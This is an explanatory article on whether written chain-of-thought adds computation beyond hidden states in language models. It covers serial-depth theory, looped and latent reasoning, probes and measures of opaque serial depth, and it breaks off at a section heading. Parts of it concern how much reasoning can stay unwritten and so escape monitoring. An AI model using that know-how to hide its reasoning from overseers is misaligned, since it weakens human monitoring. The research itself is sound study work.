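# Whether verbal chain-of-thought reasoning adds anything beyond hidden-state computation in language models

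## What a language model computes with and without words

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Since the early 2020s, developers and users have had these models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. These steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), raise accuracy on many problems in arithmetic, logic and planning. The models also do a great deal of computation without words, in long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer inside the network. Researchers disagree about what the written steps contribute that this internal computation could not supply alone.

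### From one token to the next

Text enters the model as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026) that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers, which the model's layers then revise one after another. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. The number of layers and the length of the vectors vary between models. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

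Within a layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw information only from itself and earlier positions. A second component then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. It computes a prediction at every position, but only the prediction at the last position, which can draw on the whole input, adds a new token to the text. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass.

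To produce another token, the model appends the first one to its input and runs again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_k$ is the text so far, $M$ is one forward pass and $\oplus$ joins the new token to the end. The software usually stores some results from earlier positions, in what engineers call a key-value cache, but this only saves time: the model would recompute exactly the same numbers from the tokens. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person who solves a problem at a whiteboard, loses all memory every ten seconds, and may add one word to the board in each interval.

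At each new position, a language model can use what its layers worked out at earlier positions, including results that never appeared in the text, whether it recomputes those hidden states or fetches them from the cache. But as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, information moves only forward to later positions and upward to higher layers, so it can get from the top layers back to the bottom ones only through an emitted token. A calculation's serial depth is the number of steps that must be done in sequence because each needs the result of the one before. Once that depth exceeds what the layers can handle in one pass, the model has to emit an intermediate result as a token and read it back as input. Complexity theorists have proved versions of this claim for idealised forms of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language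 models.

### Vectors in place of words

At first, users elicited chain of thought mostly by prompting, either with worked examples or with an instruction to think step by step. Developers of reasoning models instead train them to write a long chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), such models learn through training to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". Korbak and colleagues point out that this training often rewards only the final answer. Training then changes the chain of thought, much as it changes hidden states, in whatever ways help produce correct answers, and the reward does not require the chain of thought to report the model's computation accurately.

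It is tempting to picture a verbal process and a hidden one running side by side. But hidden states produce every word of the chain of thought, and a word that returns as input becomes hidden states again. So the contrast that experiments can test is whether an intermediate result must pass through a word on its way to the next step. *Tyler* (2026), a proposal for combining the two methods, has notation that makes the difference easy to see. In ordinary generation the input grows by

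$$x_{t+1} = [x_t;\ \mathrm{emb}(a_t)]$$

where $a_t$ is the token that the model has just picked and $\mathrm{emb}(a_t)$ is its vector. In latent reasoning, the name for multi-step computation that stays in hidden states, it can grow by

$$x_{t+1} = [x_t;\ z_t]$$

where $z_t$ stands for one or more vectors that correspond to no word at all. The first route is very narrow. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 entries can carry at most about 17 bits of information. A vector of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, occupies some 65,000 bits, though a model surely puts only part of that space to use.

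Several designs take the second route. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) covers two of them, COCONUT and CODI. COCONUT learns in stages, with vectors gradually replacing segments of the written reasoning, while CODI learns to compress a written rationale into vectors. A looped transformer, also known as a recurrent-depth model, passes its hidden state through the same layers several times before it emits a token, which adds depth without adding text. Looping may already be used in commercial products. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported on a technique that makes OpenAI's Astra reveal less of its reasoning, which an anonymous source identified as recurrent depth. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny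 this. Pachocki said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. If so, Astra would still have to write down much of its longer reasoning.

### Reading hidden states and changing them

Researchers can't tell what a hidden state contains by looking at it, so they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the hidden-state vector. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for instance, tests whether probes can recover how many brackets are still open at each step of a bracket-matching task, or which arithmetic operation a step involves. If a simple probe succeeds on examples it has not seen, the information is present in accessible form, though the model may not use it.

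Researchers report many probe results as AUROC scores. For a probe that predicts whether an answer will be right, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines the score as the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1.0 is perfect. A probe can score well merely by detecting hard questions, which models get wrong more often. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question prevents this.

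Activation patching tests whether the model uses a hidden state. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs each prompt once, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the hidden state at one layer and position with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that hidden state held enough information to change the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere.

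Evidence that a hidden state contains information can disagree with evidence that the information affects the model's answers. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the hidden state at the first reasoning step predicted whether the reasoning would succeed with an AUROC of 0.787, but the paper concludes that this signal predicts success without causing it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. On a task about judging causes, a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B scored only 0.52, barely better than chance. But when the researchers steered the model with directions derived from the same hidden states, the accuracy of its immediate answers rose to 86%, higher than with chain of thought.

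### Three senses of "adds"

Asking whether written reasoning adds anything can mean asking whether writing lets the model compute more than it otherwise could, whether its answer depends on what the written steps say, or whether the text shows how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it shows how the model reached its answer.

A program's writing can extend what it can compute, and the result can depend on that writing, even though nobody could learn the method by reading it. Levy and colleagues give a small example using the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A formula gives each number from all those before it. A program with no memory of its own could write down each number and reread the list to find the next. It needs the list, and if someone altered the 5, the 42 would come out wrong. But the list does not contain the formula.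 A different program might work out two numbers at a time and write down only every other one. A third might add ten to each number it writes and subtract ten when it reads, so a reader would see 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and draw the wrong conclusions.

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose driving and robot actions from camera images. When they replaced a model's own reasoning with an incorrect text, its navigation score (F1, a combined measure of misses and false alarms) fell from 72.14% to 11.84%, so the action depended heavily on the words. Yet models that chose the action first and explained it afterwards performed better than models that reasoned first. Lin and colleagues stress that the two groups were also trained differently, so the difference in performance may not be due to the order alone. They also caution that removing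 the chain of thought and scoring what remains does not directly measure hidden computation, because the removal may change that computation too. The same caution applies to text-only models.

### Wang's three hypotheses

In the April position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) asks which part of the process is responsible when extra intermediate computation helps. Wang separates three factors and pairs each with a hypothesis: the meaning of the visible text (S), the path of hidden states that carry the model's intermediate commitments (Z), and the amount of serial computation, whatever form it takes (B).

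Under H1, multi-step reasoning happens mainly in hidden-state trajectories, and the text is only a partial interface to them. Commitments to an answer should often form in hidden states before the text expresses them, or without any text, and changing those states should change the reasoning even where the written steps are missing or misleading. Under H2, reasoning depends mainly on the visible text. Editing the meaning of a written step should then change the answer more reliably than any other intervention, and the model's commitment to an answer should develop along with the text. Under H0, most of the gain comes from additional serial computation, regardless of its format. An equal amount of computation in another format should then recover most of the benefit, so search, or even meaningless text, could often replace a well-argued chain of thought.

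Few experiments can distinguish between these hypotheses. Asking a model to reason in words gives it more text, more forward passes and a different series of hidden states at the same time, so a rise in accuracy is consistent with every hypothesis. Methods that reason in vectors have a similar problem because they usually add rounds of computation too. Wang proposes a design with six conditions: a baseline, a change to the meaning of the text, a control text of similar length without the relevant content, a targeted change to hidden states, a sham change to hidden states, and extra computation with no targeted change to the text or hidden states.

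Wang finds the best support for H2 in existing studies of systems that force the answer to go through the text, such as those in which a model writes formal steps and a separate solver executes them. Ordinary chain of thought has no such constraint, and it often leaves out things that influenced the answer. Evidence for H0 includes the benefits of sampling many answers or searching among them, and the finding that filler tokens, meaningless strings put in place of the reasoning, preserve much of the gain on some tasks. Wang objects that computational budget alone cannot explain why particular hidden states predict success, or why altering them improves it. Evidence for H1 includes probes that detect whether an answer is correct before the model has finished writing it, and experiments in which steering a few internal features improved reasoning without chain of thought. Wang concedes that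 many of these interventions lack a control that uses the same amount of computation.

Wang also compared methods with matched budgets on three models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On GSM8K-Platinum, a set of school mathematics problems, hidden-state methods beat the runner-up by 1.9 percentage points. Text-based methods led by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and methods that simply used more computation led by 3.4 points on competition mathematics. No method was clearly best on a programming test. On the school problems, corrupting the text while keeping the key hidden states did 4.9 points less damage than corrupting those states while keeping the text. On HotpotQA, it did 1.9 points more damage.

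Wang concludes from this that H1 is the best default, except where a task requires the model to write out its reasoning or rewards search. But these exceptions partly result from how Wang set up the tasks. Success on HotpotQA depended on a written retrieval plan, and the competition problems came with a search procedure and a verifier to rank candidates. The results are stronger evidence that a task's set-up decides which factor matters than that any one set-up is the normal case. H1 can also explain much of the evidence for H0, because it allows that serial computation helps by making more hidden-state computation possible. Wang criticises H0 for the same kind of flexibility.

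Results from reasoning models are somewhat harder to reconcile with the default. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers used probes to try to read the final answer from hidden states before the chain of thought began. The probes did considerably worse on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, than on models without reasoning training, on every dataset except one. Pushing GPT-OSS 20B's hidden states towards the other answer at that stage almost never changed its final answer. The researchers suspect that in reasoning models the decisive computation happens largely during the chain of thought. H1 is still compatible with these results, since hidden states also do computation while the model writes. But the simpler explanation, that the answer is there before the chain of thought begins and the words merely follow, fits such models badly.

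### Being wrong, noticing and recovering

A second question is whether a model needs words to correct its mistakes. A model can reread a written step, find the error and try something else, and this looks like one of the more useful things that writing could do. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (February 2026), Cui and Ye studied one looped transformer and concluded that hidden computation alone provides "the ability to be wrong, notice, and recover".

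Each part of that claim needs its own evidence. To be wrong in the relevant sense, a model must temporarily favour a false answer before it finishes computing. To notice the error, it must have an internal signal that marks the answer as mistaken, beyond the later shift in its preference. To recover, it must move to a better answer because of that signal. A model could also go from a wrong answer to a right one without noticing anything, if its early guesses are crude and its later ones improve simply because it has done more computation.

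## How writing a step down adds serial computation

Suppose a model with 32 layers arrives at a useful intermediate result in layer 30 while it processes the fifth token of a problem. At the sixth token, attention in layer 31 can draw on that result. Attention in layer 3 can't, because each layer takes its input only from the layer directly below. If $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ computes, then

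$$h_i^{\ell} = F_\ell\left(h_1^{\ell-1}, \ldots, h_i^{\ell-1}\right)$$

Later positions can still use the result, but only in the two layers above it. Each step that depends on the previous one happens one layer higher, so a single pass cannot perform more of these steps in a row than the model has layers, however long the text is.

A sampled token avoids the limit because it enters again at layer 1, where all 32 layers can work on it. After $T$ tokens, the model may have completed a chain of dependent steps up to $32T$ layers long. However, a token carries much less information than a hidden state. Writing out one hidden state of 4,096 numbers in full would take almost 4,000 tokens. This hardly matters for many problems, because the intermediate result is small.

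### Five cups and 64 swaps

Five cups stand in a row. Someone makes 64 swaps, each exchanging the cups at two positions, and the task is to give the final order. There are only 120 possible orders, so the answer takes less than seven bits and could fit in a single token. A model with a chain of thought can write down the order after every swap. Each of the 64 steps then needs only the previous order and the next swap.

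A network can also solve the problem without writing, by combining swaps before it knows which cups they move. Suppose the first swap exchanges positions 1 and 2 and the next exchanges positions 2 and 3. Together they take the cup at position 1 to position 3, the cup at 2 to 1 and the cup at 3 to 2, whichever cups those are. The network can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at the same time, which leaves 32 rearrangements. Another round leaves 16, and after six rounds there is one. This takes 63 combinations, about as much work as the written method, but the longest sequence of dependent steps is 6 instead of 64. Doubling the number of swaps to 128 would double the length of the written chain but add only one round for the network.

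So a model with enough layers for six rounds could answer at once. But a model has a fixed number of layers, and a long enough list of swaps will need more than that unless there is a shortcut. Some problems have one. If a marker moves round a circle, its final position depends only on how many moves of each kind there were, and a network can count them all in one wide step. Cups are harder because the order of the swaps matters. It matters with three or four cups too, but rearrangements of so few objects can be broken down into stages that a form of counting can handle. These rearrangements form what algebraists call a solvable group, and *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists problems of that kind among those that need only a fixed number of rounds. Five is the smallest number of cups for which this breakdown fails, so theorists work with the 120 rearrangements of five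 objects, known as $S_5$, or with the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce, known as $A_5$.

### What the theorems establish

Complexity theorists make the argument precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through on its way from an input to the output. Gates that do not depend on one another can work simultaneously, so depth measures how long a computation takes with unlimited processors. The classes in the table describe how these quantities grow with the length $n$ of the input. In the three circuit classes, the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

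| Class | What it allows | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Fixed depth; AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs per gate | Adding two numbers |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus majority gates, which make counting possible | Sorting; tracking three or four cups |
| NC¹ | Depth proportional to log $n$; two inputs per gate | Tracking five cups |
| L | A computer whose working memory grows only as log $n$ | Following a trail of links through a list |
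| P | A computer whose running time grows as a fixed power of $n$ | Solving systems of linear equations |

Provided that one program can generate the circuits for all input lengths, each class contains those above it.

Without chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that stores each number with about log $n$ bits can compute only functions in TC⁰. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved this in earlier work, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that essentially all known results on transformers without chain of thought point to the same class. A model needs about log $n$ bits to average over $n$ positions accurately enough to count. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that with a constant number of bits the model can compute only functions in AC⁰. It then cannot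 tell, for inputs of every length, whether a string has an odd or even number of ones.

How far a chain of thought extends these limits depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

Here $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens before it answers. $\mathsf{TIME}$ and $\mathsf{SPACE}$ are the sets that a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can solve within that amount of time or memory, up to constant factors. A chain that grows only as log $n$ keeps the transformer within L, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which a chain this short would help. A chain proportional to $n$ is enough to simulate any machine that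 reads its input once and keeps track of finitely many states. Such a machine can solve the cup problem with 120 states. If the chain can grow as any fixed power of $n$, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

The proof of the lower bound uses a transformer to simulate a Turing machine, which has an internal state and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. To compute the next step, it adds up all past moves to find the head's current position, then looks up the most recent token that records a symbol written there. The proof assumes that attention can pick out positions and average them exactly, that a position does not attend to itself, and that each layer can normalise a chosen part of the hidden state. Ordinary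 models depart slightly from all of these assumptions. The upper bounds hold without them.

Li and colleagues show that a transformer with $T$ written steps can reproduce any circuit of $T$ gates, even at constant precision, as long as the number of entries in its vectors grows with log $n$, where $n$ is the input length. Their proof allows a different network for every input length, so with chains of polynomial length, transformers can solve every problem in P/poly, a class larger than P. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably cannot solve without it.

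"Probably" is necessary because nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If they were equal, circuits of fixed depth could track five cups. Researchers still listed the question as open in September 2026. AI systems have since settled a related question. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI proved in November that the classes VP and VNP differ, which theorists had long regarded as a warm-up for P versus NP. But that result concerns circuits that add and multiply, and it does not settle what majority gates can do. At constant precision no conjecture is necessary, because mathematicians proved decades ago that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute whether the number of ones in their input is odd, whereas a transformer that writes a running tally can.

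### When the chain is indispensable

These theorems show that suitable transformers exist. He and colleagues asked instead what any given transformer could still do if someone removed the content of its chain. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that circuits of a fixed depth $d$ and size at most $n^s$ can reach on it:

$$\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C} \Pr\left[C(x,r) = y(x)\right]$$

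where $C$ ranges over those circuits, $x$ is a random input, $r$ is a string of random bits and $y(x)$ is the right answer. Measuring average accuracy matters, because a problem may defeat every shallow circuit on a few inputs and still be easy on nearly all the others. On random products of $A_5$ rearrangements there is no such escape. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ (in a slightly strengthened sense), the ceiling there falls to the rate of guessing, 1 in 60, as inputs grow.

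He and colleagues proved that replacing a finished chain with anything that ignores its content lowers accuracy to the ceiling or below, regardless of how the model was trained. This includes filler tokens, whose content is fixed in advance. The model can process all of them in one pass, so they add positions to work in but no depth. A model with polynomially many filler tokens therefore stays within TC⁰. Filler can help with problems that split into many parallel parts, as some experiments have found.

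A companion theorem states that if a shallow circuit can produce chains whose distribution is an average distance $\eta$ from that of the model's own chains (0 if the two are identical, 1 if they never overlap), the model's accuracy can exceed the ceiling by at most $\eta$. A chain that raises accuracy well above the ceiling must therefore contain tokens that build on one another over a growing number of rounds. Text that a model could have produced in one go, such as a restatement of the question or a stock explanation, cannot do this. The chain still need not be readable or accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

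In experiments by He and colleagues, the number of layers limited how many steps small transformers trained on $A_5$ could track without a chain. With the running product as a training signal at every position, models with 2, 4 and 8 layers could track about 8, 30 and 110 steps, so each doubling of the layers let them track almost four times as many. Models that wrote down every running product solved all lengths tested, up to 128.

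### Written steps compared with loops

A looped transformer can also gain depth without writing tokens if its number of loops may grow with the input. In a 2025 paper, Saunshi and colleagues proved that looped transformers can reproduce any deterministic chain of thought in the same number of iterations. Merrill and Sabharwal showed the same year that a logarithmic number of loops achieves more than a logarithmic number of written steps. Xu and Sato review and extend both results in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025). Vectors can carry far more than tokens, as He and colleagues point out, which may reduce how many steps a task requires. On a serial task, however, that number must still grow with the input, so a fixed number of loops or hidden steps would not be enough.

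Xu and Sato represent a computation as a graph in which each node combines the results of earlier nodes. A chain of thought computes one node at a time, so the number of tokens it needs is proportional to the size of the graph. A looped model can compute all nodes at the same depth together, so the number of loops it needs is proportional to the depth. The graph for the cup problem has 63 nodes and a depth of 6. The looped model's hidden states need enough bandwidth to hold many partial results at once. It also needs more parameters as the graph grows, whereas a chain of thought needs only enough to compute a single node.

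Xu and Sato proved that loops with a budget of $\log^k n$ iterations can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, the class solvable by majority circuits of depth $\log^k n$. The same number of written steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. Loops are therefore stronger at this budget if the two classes differ, which is again a conjecture. The advantage would be in speed, because long chains of written steps can still solve every problem in P.

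Xu and Sato trained a looped two-layer block to combine 64 rearrangements of five objects. It scored 0.8%, which is chance, with two or four loops and 100% with six, the number needed to combine them in pairs. Chain-of-thought models were still at chance with 16 written steps and reached 100% with 32, but only under a training method that removes written steps gradually. When the researchers simply kept every second step from the start, 32 steps were not enough and the model needed all 64. On arithmetic expressions, the looped model scored 99.4% with four loops and the chain-of-thought model 82.5% with 64 written steps, although the looped model had the longer expressions. Counting iterations favors the loops, since each loop recomputes every position while a written step adds only one. Xu and Sato justify the comparison by arguing that a loop and a written step take similar time on modern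 hardware.

In Xu and Sato's analysis, chain of thought has an advantage over hidden reasoning when a problem calls for randomness. One example is estimating how many true-or-false settings satisfy a logical formula that is an OR of several ANDs. Sampling random settings gives a good estimate quickly, and no known deterministic method is as good. A model that samples its tokens makes random choices as it reasons, so it can carry out the random method. Hidden steps, as Xu and Sato define them, are deterministic until the model emits an output token. So if some problems can be approximated efficiently only with randomness, chain of thought can approximate answers that hidden reasoning cannot.

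This assumption is less secure than the others, although Xu and Sato call it standard. Many complexity theorists expect that polynomial-time algorithms don't need randomness, and a strong form of that conjecture would make the assumption false. Even if the assumption holds, the advantage comes from the sampling and has little to do with words. The proof does not cover a looped model that receives random numbers between its loops. The accompanying experiment, on colouring a graph so that neighbours differ, has a similar limitation. Chain-of-thought models spread their answers more evenly over the valid colourings than looped models did, but their training data also included the random choices that produced each colouring.

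### Measuring how much can stay unwritten

If long serial computation has to pass through text, people who read the text can observe at least part of it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much serial computation an architecture allows without interpretable intermediate steps. It represents everything a model does between prompt and answer as one large circuit and marks the points where the circuit's contents are interpretable. In an ordinary language model, these points are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation between such points, using the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

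Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. Each gate may combine two numbers, such as by adding them, or apply a simple function to one number. Adding four numbers therefore has depth 2, and adding $D$ numbers has depth $\log_2 D$. For Google's open Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest version they analysed to 11,662 for the largest. The bounds grow slowly with text length. For the smallest model, the bound is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens.

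Architecture affects opaque depth much more. With $L$ layers and vectors of length $D$, the opaque depth of a standard transformer grows as $L(\log T + \log D)$. Reasoning in vectors that nobody can interpret multiplies this depth by the number of reasoning steps. If the model can also store such vectors in a permanent memory and return to them later, its layers and text length no longer bound the depth. Text diffusion models, which refine a whole draft of text over several rounds, keep a low opaque depth because every draft consists of tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that these drafts may still explain less than a chain of thought does.

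A model's opaque serial depth depends on what counts as interpretable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave partly to judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a fixed standard in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Under the definition published by their organisation, Redwood Research, a point in the computation counts as interpretable if the model learned what to output there from ordinary human-readable material, if developers have not since added outputs that lack human-readable meaning, and if they have not turned the outputs into a code for something else, such as hidden states. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not change whether a point counts, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible in practice. Developers can therefore calculate the depth before they train a model, but a low figure does not guarantee that anyone can follow the text.

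For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximate formula

$$\text{layers} \times \left(4\lceil \log_2 D \rceil + \lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 17\right)$$

A model with 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 32,768 tokens would have a depth of $32 \times (48 + 15 + 17) = 2{,}560$. Doubling the length of the text adds 32. Looping all the layers four times would raise the depth to about 10,000, and 1,000 steps of reasoning in vectors would raise it to about 2.6 million. These figures are not comparable with the bounds for Gemma above, because Redwood Research allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years, so Redwood Research argues that even doubling it through looping would equal years of normal growth.

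The measure has known faults. Redwood Research thinks the high figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an artefact of operations that are very serial but involve hardly any computation. The more basic problem is that opaque depth is only an upper limit on how long an unwritten calculation could be, and a model may use only a small part of it.

### From capacity to behaviour

All the expressivity theorems are about inputs that grow without limit. At any single length, a large enough circuit could store every answer in a table, so the theorems can't be used to calculate the number of swaps at which a particular commercial model must start writing. They also don't guarantee that training will find a solution that exists. He and colleagues trained models without a chain on another group of 60 rearrangements, for which a shallow circuit can give the right answer every time. At a length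 of 128, the models' accuracy was only about a quarter. They had learned the part of the answer that depends on counting and were guessing the rest.

The same gap appears when models do write. He and colleagues trained some models to write only every $k$-th running product, and none did better than chance unless it wrote all of them. Yet their four-layer model without a chain could follow about 30 steps in one pass, so it surely had the capacity to combine two elements between written steps. The failure more likely comes from training, which rewarded that model for every intermediate product but didn't reward the others for the products they skipped.

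The theory explains the behavior of large models even less well. He and colleagues described the $A_5$ problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object, to Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Without a chain, no model scored above 3%, even with just four rotations. But they did equally badly on groups for which a shallow circuit exists, so the limit on circuit depth doesn't explain their failure. With its full chain, the 32-billion-parameter version got 62% right at four rotations and 29% at eight. Beyond eight, no model exceeded 7.5%, although in principle a chain of thought can handle any number of rotations.

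Hidden reasoning falls short of its capacity too. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small CODI model, which reasons in vectors, on calculations of the form

$$s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

The model had six vectors to reason in, enough in principle to hold every intermediate result of a seven-step problem. Liang and Pan could read every intermediate result from the hidden states on problems with two or three steps, but on longer problems they could reliably recover only the last one or two. The arithmetic makes it possible to skip earlier steps. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50, for example, leaves only five possible results, so most of what came before no longer affects the answer. When Liang and Pan used a prime modulus, for which every multiplier except zero preserves the earlier information, accuracy dropped and the intermediate results largely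 disappeared from the hidden states.

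## What models can do when they may not write their reasoning

Theory sets an upper limit on what a model can compute before it has to write, and Liang and Pan's experiment suggests that trained models may stay well below it. To measure how much real models can do without writing, researchers give a model the same questions twice, once letting it reason step by step and once requiring it to answer immediately. The score for immediate answers is called no-CoT performance, and the difference between the two scores is the gain from writing.

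### Where written steps raise accuracy

Most of the gain from chain of thought that researchers had reported by 2024 came from problems with formal rules. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, gathered 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph, 12.3 points on mathematics, and 6.9 on logic. On all other kinds of task, models averaged 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without it. Sprague and colleagues do not count this difference as an improvement, because writing out the reasoning also uses more computation.

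Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave the same result. Chain of thought raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and by up to 41.6 points on MATH, a harder set. It added little or nothing on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, includes both kinds of question. As much as 95% of the gain there came from items where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

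Solving a word problem requires making a plan, such as a set of equations, and carrying it out. Sprague and colleagues tested these stages separately. Models carried out a plan more accurately in written steps than when they had to give the result at once, and an external solver was more accurate still. So writing helped mainly with carrying out the plan, where each result depends on earlier ones, which is consistent with the argument from serial depth. But chain of thought brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, even though its questions require models to combine several facts, perhaps because a few short steps fit into a single pass.

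Writing out reasoning can also make a model's answers worse. In a 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues looked for such cases among psychology experiments in which people do worse when they put their thinking into words. In one experiment, the subject sees strings of letters that follow a hidden grammar, then judges whether new strings follow it too. On this task, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored up to 36.3 points lower than GPT-4o answering directly. The two models also differ in training, but Liu and colleagues also found that a single model scored lower when prompted to write out its reasoning than when prompted to answer directly.

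*Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compared conventional models with reasoning models on a wider range of problems, including calendar planning, navigation and spatial reasoning. It found that step-by-step scratchpads could help with every task it tested. Most of these problems have definite rules and many dependent steps, so the result extends the 2024 pattern more than it contradicts it.

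Newer models can do more without writing their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026, reports how well models answer GSM1k, a set of problems written to resemble GSM8K, when they must answer immediately. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 84% right and its successor GPT-6 Astra got 97%. Writing once added more than 60 points on this kind of problem, but it can add at most three for GPT-6 Astra. The gain from chain of thought therefore depends on both the model and the task, and the figures from 2024 are weak evidence of where today's models need to write.

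### Two facts in one pass

Factual questions let researchers look at the intermediate step itself. To complete "The mother of the singer of Superstition is", a model has to recall that Stevie Wonder sang the song, and then who his mother was. This is a two-hop question, and Stevie Wonder, whom it never names, is the bridge entity.

If the model takes both steps, its hidden states should represent Stevie Wonder. Researchers can train a probe to detect this representation at the position of the word "Superstition". They can also feed the hidden state from a middle layer straight into the model's final scoring step and see whether "Stevie" scores highly. When the method works, it often shows the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, emerging at the position of the song title. Attention then carries this information to the last position, where higher layers look up his mother.

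The second lookup can fail even if the model has stored both facts. Suppose a 32-layer model retrieves facts about singers' families in layers 15 to 20. If it identifies Stevie Wonder by layer 12, those layers can use the result. If it identifies him only in layer 24, the layers that could have retrieved his mother's name have already run. In a 2024 paper, Biran and colleagues tested this explanation by copying hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones and letting the model continue from there. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had answered wrongly, at least one of many possible copies led to the right answer. This criterion is lenient, but the result still shows that models often obtained the information they needed too late to use it. Writing out "Stevie Wonder" solves the problem in the same way, because the name then enters the model again at the first layer.

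A correct answer is weaker evidence of unwritten reasoning than it seems, because a model may be able to skip the intermediate step. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may have appeared in the same training documents so often that a model gives the right country without working out the year. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. Among the remaining questions whose separate facts the models knew, the best models answered about 80% correctly when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. The intermediate answer also appeared in hidden states more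 often for the kinds of question that models answered well.

Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out memorised answers in another way, by training models on invented facts. Their models, which included Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but could combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining. So latent two-hop reasoning exists, and the failures may be largely due to how the models learned the facts. A real fact appears in many contexts during pretraining, so a model may store it in several layers. A fact learned in brief extra training may be stored in only one place, which could be too low in the network for the second hop.

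### Longer chains of recall

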